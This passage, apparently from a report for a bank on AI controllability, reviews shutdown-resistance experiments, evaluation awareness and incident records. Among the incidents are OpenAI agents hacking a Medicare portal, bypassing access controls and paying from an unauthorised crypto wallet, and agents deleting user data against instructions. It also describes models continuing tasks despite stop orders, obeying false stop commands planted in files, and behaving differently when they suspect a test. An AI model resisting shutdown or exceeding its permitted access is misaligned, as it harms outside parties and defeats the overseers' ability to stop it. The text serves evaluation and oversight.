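The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, an American non-profit. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish first reported them in 2025. As Thorstad describes the design, the researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model managed to keep answering questions.

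OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction about how to treat it. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when they gave the instruction priority over all others.

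*The Law of Stop* reports that most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above the user's messages. Developers normally put their most important rules in the system prompt, so a bank that followed this practice could have made its agent harder to stop.

These rates are historical, since developers have replaced all three models. Thorstad also thinks they are fairly weak evidence about dangerous situations, because the experiment used a single task that involved no serious harm, and after a clear instruction most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. These objections weaken the experiment more as evidence of catastrophe than as a way to assess a bank. The bank's agent will also be doing an ordinary task when the stop order comes, and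 the bank might easily forget to tell it which instruction has priority.

### The argument over conflicting instructions

Google DeepMind researchers offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a report on their own version of the experiment. The user had asked the model to finish the maths problems and had also, in effect, asked it to stop before finishing. The model may not have known which request mattered more. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions:

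| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is complete | 100% |

They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early. The 7% is therefore not comparable with Palisade's rates, which include only successful resistance. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

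The fourth condition is the most informative. If the model had valued its own survival, the threat of replacement should have brought back some resistance, but the model did not resist. The researchers concluded that the original set-up was too ambiguous to show whether models have a drive to survive. They did not rule out a mild drive or claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Their wording also told the model exactly which command to run to comply, because the model had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown.

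A reader of the report objected that the explanation supports the main point, because theorists had predicted that a model would avoid shutdown in order to finish its task, even without a survival instinct. The reader added that an explicit instruction may outweigh this reasoning in one experiment, but nobody can write one for every harmful action that might help with a task. One person replied that the experiment is evidence only of reasoning about the task at hand, not of a general tendency toward self-preservation acquired in training.

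Both sides can accept the data but disagree about what to expect from more capable models, which the experiment can't settle. For the bank's operators, the cause of a failed stop matters mainly because it affects the remedy. If ambiguity is the cause, clearer instructions should help, and the bank can test whether they do. But Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own set-up and found them less effective than its own wording. If two careful teams can write instructions with the same intention and get different results, the bank can't tell how well its own instruction will work just by reading it.

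Later work suggests that prompt wording may not fully explain why models resist shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers found that attempts at self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that companies rarely use such language. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz then tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Some models interfered, although Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the team's prompts contained no such emphasis. Protecting another model differs from refusing one's own shutdown, so this result only somewhat weakens the explanation based on prompts.

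### Shutdown tests on 2026 models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of recent models. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a stop request and recorded what a model did next. This method can turn any recorded task into a shutdown test. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

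A model can reasonably doubt a stop request, because anyone could have written it. Biyani and colleagues therefore named a trusted operator and gave the model a tool for checking the operator's cryptographic signature. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check the signature. Across all seven models, the share of responses that failed to comply was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

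They also ran tests with no signature or trusted operator, and planted unauthorised stop requests in files that the models read while working. In the planted tests, stopping was the failure. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
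| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When requests carried no signature, models that rarely failed to obey genuine ones often had a high rate of obeying false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored an operator, but a line in a spreadsheet could usually stop it. An attacker could therefore halt the bank's agent by sending it an invoice containing a false command. Fable 5 had the opposite problem, ignoring genuine requests, until it could check who sent them. An assessor who measures only obedience to genuine commands would prefer Gemini's behaviour and miss its vulnerability to false ones.

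The signature check may not account for all of the large improvement seen with it, because the same tests also introduced a named operator, explicit ways to respond, and a reminder with each request. On Terminal-Bench, models rarely used the tool in the failures where they called the request suspicious, and most of those failures came from Qwen. In 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench, the model confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway.

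The wording of the request affected whether the models complied, in ways that would be hard to guess. On SWE-chat, Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop, and Kimi ignored 7.4% of requests that cited an emergency elsewhere. When Kimi was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered to stop, it sometimes took this as a reason to finish faster. The bank should therefore test the exact words its managers will send, and several alternatives.

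The timing of the request also affected failure rates, but in different directions. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a task to 6.1% near the end, when models more often gave the excuse that they had almost finished. Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because Qwen questioned the request less often late in a task.

Without the signature check, in 77% of the responses that failed to comply, the model continued with the task and declared no refusal or delay. A bank that counted only explicit refusals in its logs would miss most of these failures.

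Four of the seven models (Gemini, Grok, GPT and Fable) had no failures on SWE-chat in 3,000 tests each. The tests reuse 50 sessions and six requests, so they are not fully independent. The upper limit on each model's failure rate is about 0.1% if every test is treated as independent, and about 6% if each session is treated as a single trial. The true limit lies somewhere between these figures.

The tests also don't show that an agent would halt. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' proposed commands, so a reply that agrees to stop shows only what the model would do next. Khan's and Joshi's tests address a different part of the problem, actions already under way. Munirathinam's trials found a much lower stop rate, but they used different models, a different set-up and plain text requests, so they don't contradict these results.

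Researchers have wanted more from an agent that accepts correction than stopping on request. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that such an agent should tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that persuaded the bank's managers never to give a stop order would pass every test in ShutdownMod.

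### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. It weakens all of these experiments, because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested than it would in deployment. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. AISI also reports that several of the properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

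A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent obeys 99% of stop orders when it suspects a test and 80% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of an assessor's trials, the assessor will measure

0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 80% ≈ 98%.

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real work, the bank will get

0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 80% ≈ 82%.

More trials of the same kind would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong number.

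The 99% and 80% are invented, and evaluators mostly lack the real figures. A model can consider that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring whether this awareness changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a rate of 43% in automated audits from the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published safety report on the model. Three earlier models had rates of 32% to 36%. The rate counts transcripts in which readings of the model's internal workings connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This is a stricter measure than UK AISI's and comes from different tests, so the two percentages don't conflict. But cheema complains that the card gives little information about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

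Google DeepMind found signs in the maths experiment that a model may behave worse when it suspects a test, contrary to what one would expect. Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. Among the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, this happened in 33% of those with no prior instruction and in 89% of the smaller number with an instruction to comply. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve the puzzle.

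After a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside a test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that models can't reliably tell a simulation from real life. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For the bank, this means that a failed stop test should stay on the record even if the agent's reasoning suggests it thought the order was fake, because it might think the same about a real order.

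Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two models that were not being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Before the stop request, the average estimate was 0.92 for SWE-bench, 0.97 for Terminal-Bench and 0.43 for SWE-chat, which consists of real work. The stop request itself raised the SWE-chat average to 0.79. The judges gave a similar average, 0.81, to a separate set of transcripts from real use, so they could not easily tell the SWE-chat tests from real use. This does not show whether the tested models could.

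Recorded work therefore makes better test material than an artificial benchmark, and the bank has plenty of it. It could replay its own agent's sessions with stop orders inserted late, where the judges found them less suspicious. It could also run matched pairs of trials that differ only in how obviously they are tests, and compare how often the agent obeys. This would measure the effect that cheema wants Anthropic to report. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes methods beyond fixed tests, including monitoring models during training and deployment, simulating deployment, and having auditors actively look for failures.

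The most direct check is to give the agent genuine stop orders during ordinary work, when stopping would do little harm. If the agent ignored one order in five outside tests, it would have a 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, chance of obeying 20 such orders in a row. The bank would have to give the orders through the usual channel and in the usual words, because a special testing account would let the agent recognise them.

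## What failures of deployed systems show

Incident records can reveal weaknesses that drills and experiments miss, because real faults are unplanned and staff aren't warned to expect them. Detailed records are rare, and one of the best is from 2012 and covers ordinary trading software rather than a trained model. The firm's staff still faced the same problem that the bank's staff would face, because a fast automated system kept committing the firm's money while they tried to work out why.

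### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The trouble began with an update to the program that sent Knight's orders to the market, according to the US stock market regulator's findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked.

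The eighth server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so Power Peg no longer stopped. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders with the flag reached the eighth server, which kept trading long after it had filled them.

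Knight's senior staff noticed when the market opened that a large position was building in one account. They couldn't quickly find the source because the account collected positions from several places. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's technologists looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

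Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the program had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

Confidentiality and availability did not fail. Integrity arguably did, because one server was running code that Knight had meant to delete. That error started the bad trades, but they went on for 45 minutes because controllability failed. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It did not find that disconnecting was technically impossible, so Knight might well have passed a test of whether it could switch the system off.

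The attempted repair also shows that rollback can be unsafe. The old code was harmless only while no order carried the flag, and on 1 August many orders did. The bank could make the same mistake by restoring last month's fraud model without checking how it handles this month's payments.

Knight's compliance records had shown little of this. In 2011 its compliance department concluded that the firm met a new rule on market access. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some later reviews required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The order is therefore the regulator's account, but few AI incidents have been documented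 as thoroughly.

### Waymo's stopped cars, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding. This usually worked, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

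Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m. and answers slowed down, so some cars stayed stopped at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

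*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, including that of its emergency services. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Other Waymos got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Reports about the cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

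Nobody leaked or altered anything. Availability failed because passengers lost their taxis and the cars could not get timely answers. Controllability failed in a less familiar way, since the cars caused harm by halting as designed. A stopped car may be in a safe state on an empty side street, but not in front of an ambulance. Suspending the service didn't bring the fleet to a safe state either, because it ended the rides without clearing the streets.

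A blackout can overwhelm remote assistance because many cars need help at once. Suppose 800 cars each need a minute of help every two hours, which keeps about seven assistants busy. If a blackout makes each car need a minute of help every ten minutes, the fleet needs 80 assistants. Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation with the real figures. The company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

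Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that fewer cars ask for help. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The alert and the backup operations complement each other, because an alert is of little use without extra staff to call in.

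On 31 March 2026, Baidu's robotaxis made safety stops in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of a suspected failure in their own system, stranding some passengers on an expressway, according to Caixin Global (2026). Police said that more than 100 cars had halted and that nobody was hurt, AP reported. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger got out alone.

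### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's other cases

Knight's staff saw their problem as soon as the market opened. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, OpenAI may not have known for almost two months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

- 19 June: An internal agent, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacks a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves both public and non-public data.
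- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: Staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute have now heard about the breach, three months after it happened.

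OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file, so the portal's confidentiality failed, and its integrity failed in a minor way. Those failures were in Services Australia's system, while the controllability failure was in OpenAI's. Nobody stopped the agent, apparently because nobody knew what it was doing. Since nobody ordered it to stop, the case provides no evidence about whether it would have obeyed.

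According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an internal model got around the access controls of an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model in a test found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment from the wallet to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

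In both cases, the models' written reasoning included doubts about whether they should go ahead. The logs contained these warnings, but no one acted on them in time, as with the warnings in Knight's 97 emails. An automated grader also marked some of the answers in the hospital case as correct, which can teach a model to repeat the behaviour. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic of this kind and cut models off from the live internet during those runs. Cutting off internet access is probably more reliable than monitoring, because it works even when nobody is reading the logs.

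These agents were in internal runs, so their behavior is weaker evidence about the products customers use. But the websites and the wallet were real, and their owners hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

### Which properties failed

| Case | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No failure reported | Arguable: old code on one server | No failure reported | Failed: 45 minutes to stop the orders |
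| Waymo | No failure reported | No failure reported | Failed: rides suspended, slow answers to cars | Failed: halted cars in unsafe places |
| Medicare portal | Failed: non-public data | Minor: a test file | No failure reported | Failed: up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded it |
| Hospital bed data | Failed: access controls bypassed | No failure reported | No failure reported | Failed: nobody stepped in |
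| Cryptocurrency wallet | No failure reported | Arguable: unauthorised payment | No failure reported | Failed: discovered over two months later |

Every case in the table involves at least an arguable failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so none is purely a loss of control. An assessor who considered only those three properties would have found something wrong each time, which gives some support to the view that controllability adds little to them.

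The assessor might then have recommended too narrow a repair. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a drill. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether it could keep erroneous orders out of the market. Copying the new code to the eighth server would have been a similarly narrow repair. It would have prevented the events of 1 August 2012, but it wouldn't have helped staff stop the next faulty program.

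The table also includes two kinds of delay. Knight noticed the problem immediately but took 45 minutes to stop it. In the Medicare case, the delay came before anyone noticed the problem, and by the time someone did, there was probably nothing left to stop. A clear rule about when to disconnect would have helped Knight a great deal, but it would hardly have helped OpenAI.

### What the records leave out

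Companies have considerable freedom over what they disclose. In January 2026, Waymo's representative told the California regulator only that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company voluntarily released its count of stops while still claiming that such data are confidential. San Francisco still can't see where the cars stopped or for how long.

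According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI likewise confirmed only after a Reuters report that a swarm of its agents had targeted a German wiki. The company had signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not fit either category neatly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Other cases become public only if a user's complaint attracts enough attention. Many people learned this way that a Replit coding agent had deleted a user's database in July 2025, and that an OpenClaw agent had deleted a user's emails in early 2026, both reportedly against instructions.

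Public bodies' records have gaps too. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the blackout, against six on the previous Saturday. That count is too low, because staff were busy with the emergency and often didn't write incidents down. Waymo counted 1,593 stops, which probably overstates the obstruction because it may include cars waiting in traffic. SFCTA confused stops with cars when it reported "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number Waymo had in the area.

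Successful interventions are less likely to be reported than failed ones. If a bank's staff pause a faulty system before anyone loses money, there is no incident to report. Published incidents therefore show the pause function mostly when it failed. Even a complete collection of them can show how control fails but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the systems ran. OpenAI mentions "billions" of runs, but it is unclear how many of them gave an agent a chance to misbehave, or how many cases were missed. So even if all 19 cases had come from a review of two billion runs, the resulting rate of about one in 100 million would be close to meaningless. For controllability, the relevant total is the number of times somebody needed to intervene, which no one publishes.

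### What incident reports should record

Existing incident databases mostly describe harm. In the OECD's incident monitor, the entry *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) has fields such as industry, affected stakeholders, type of harm and severity. These fields are useful for studying who gets hurt, but they don't show whether an operator tried to stop the system.

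To measure controllability, a report would need to record at least:

- the time when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when someone gave a command, when the system's last unwanted action took effect, and when the system reached a safe state;
- the command, the channel it travelled through, and whether the person who gave it had the authority to do so;
- the outcome, including any in-flight actions that completed and any whose outcome nobody can determine;
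- the source of each time, since the system's own log may be wrong;
- the total number of attempts to intervene over the same period, including the successful ones, and the amount of use.

The last item matters most for comparing systems. Suppose the bank's staff intervene 120 times in a year and two interventions fail. The observed failure rate is 1.7%, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 5%. If the bank reports only the two failures, a regulator can't distinguish it from a bank whose staff intervened four times and failed twice. Counting failures alone would also reward a bank whose staff never tried to intervene.

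California defines a "stoppage event" as any stop of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside assistance. This is a reasonable starting point because the threshold is measurable and the definition doesn't require an injury, so it includes near misses as well as accidents. A similar rule for the bank could cover every attempt to override, pause or roll back its system, whether or not a customer lost money.

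Australia may soon be able to collect such data. The government plans to require the reporting of AI breaches and create a regulator, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (The Express Tribune, 2026). If the new rules define a breach as unauthorised access, they will cover incidents like the Medicare case but not failures like those of Knight Capital and the stranded cars.

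Waymo fairly objects to counting events automatically, arguing that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed help. But a regulator could have experts review a random sample of 200 of the 1,593 stops and estimate the share in which the car needed help to within about seven percentage points.
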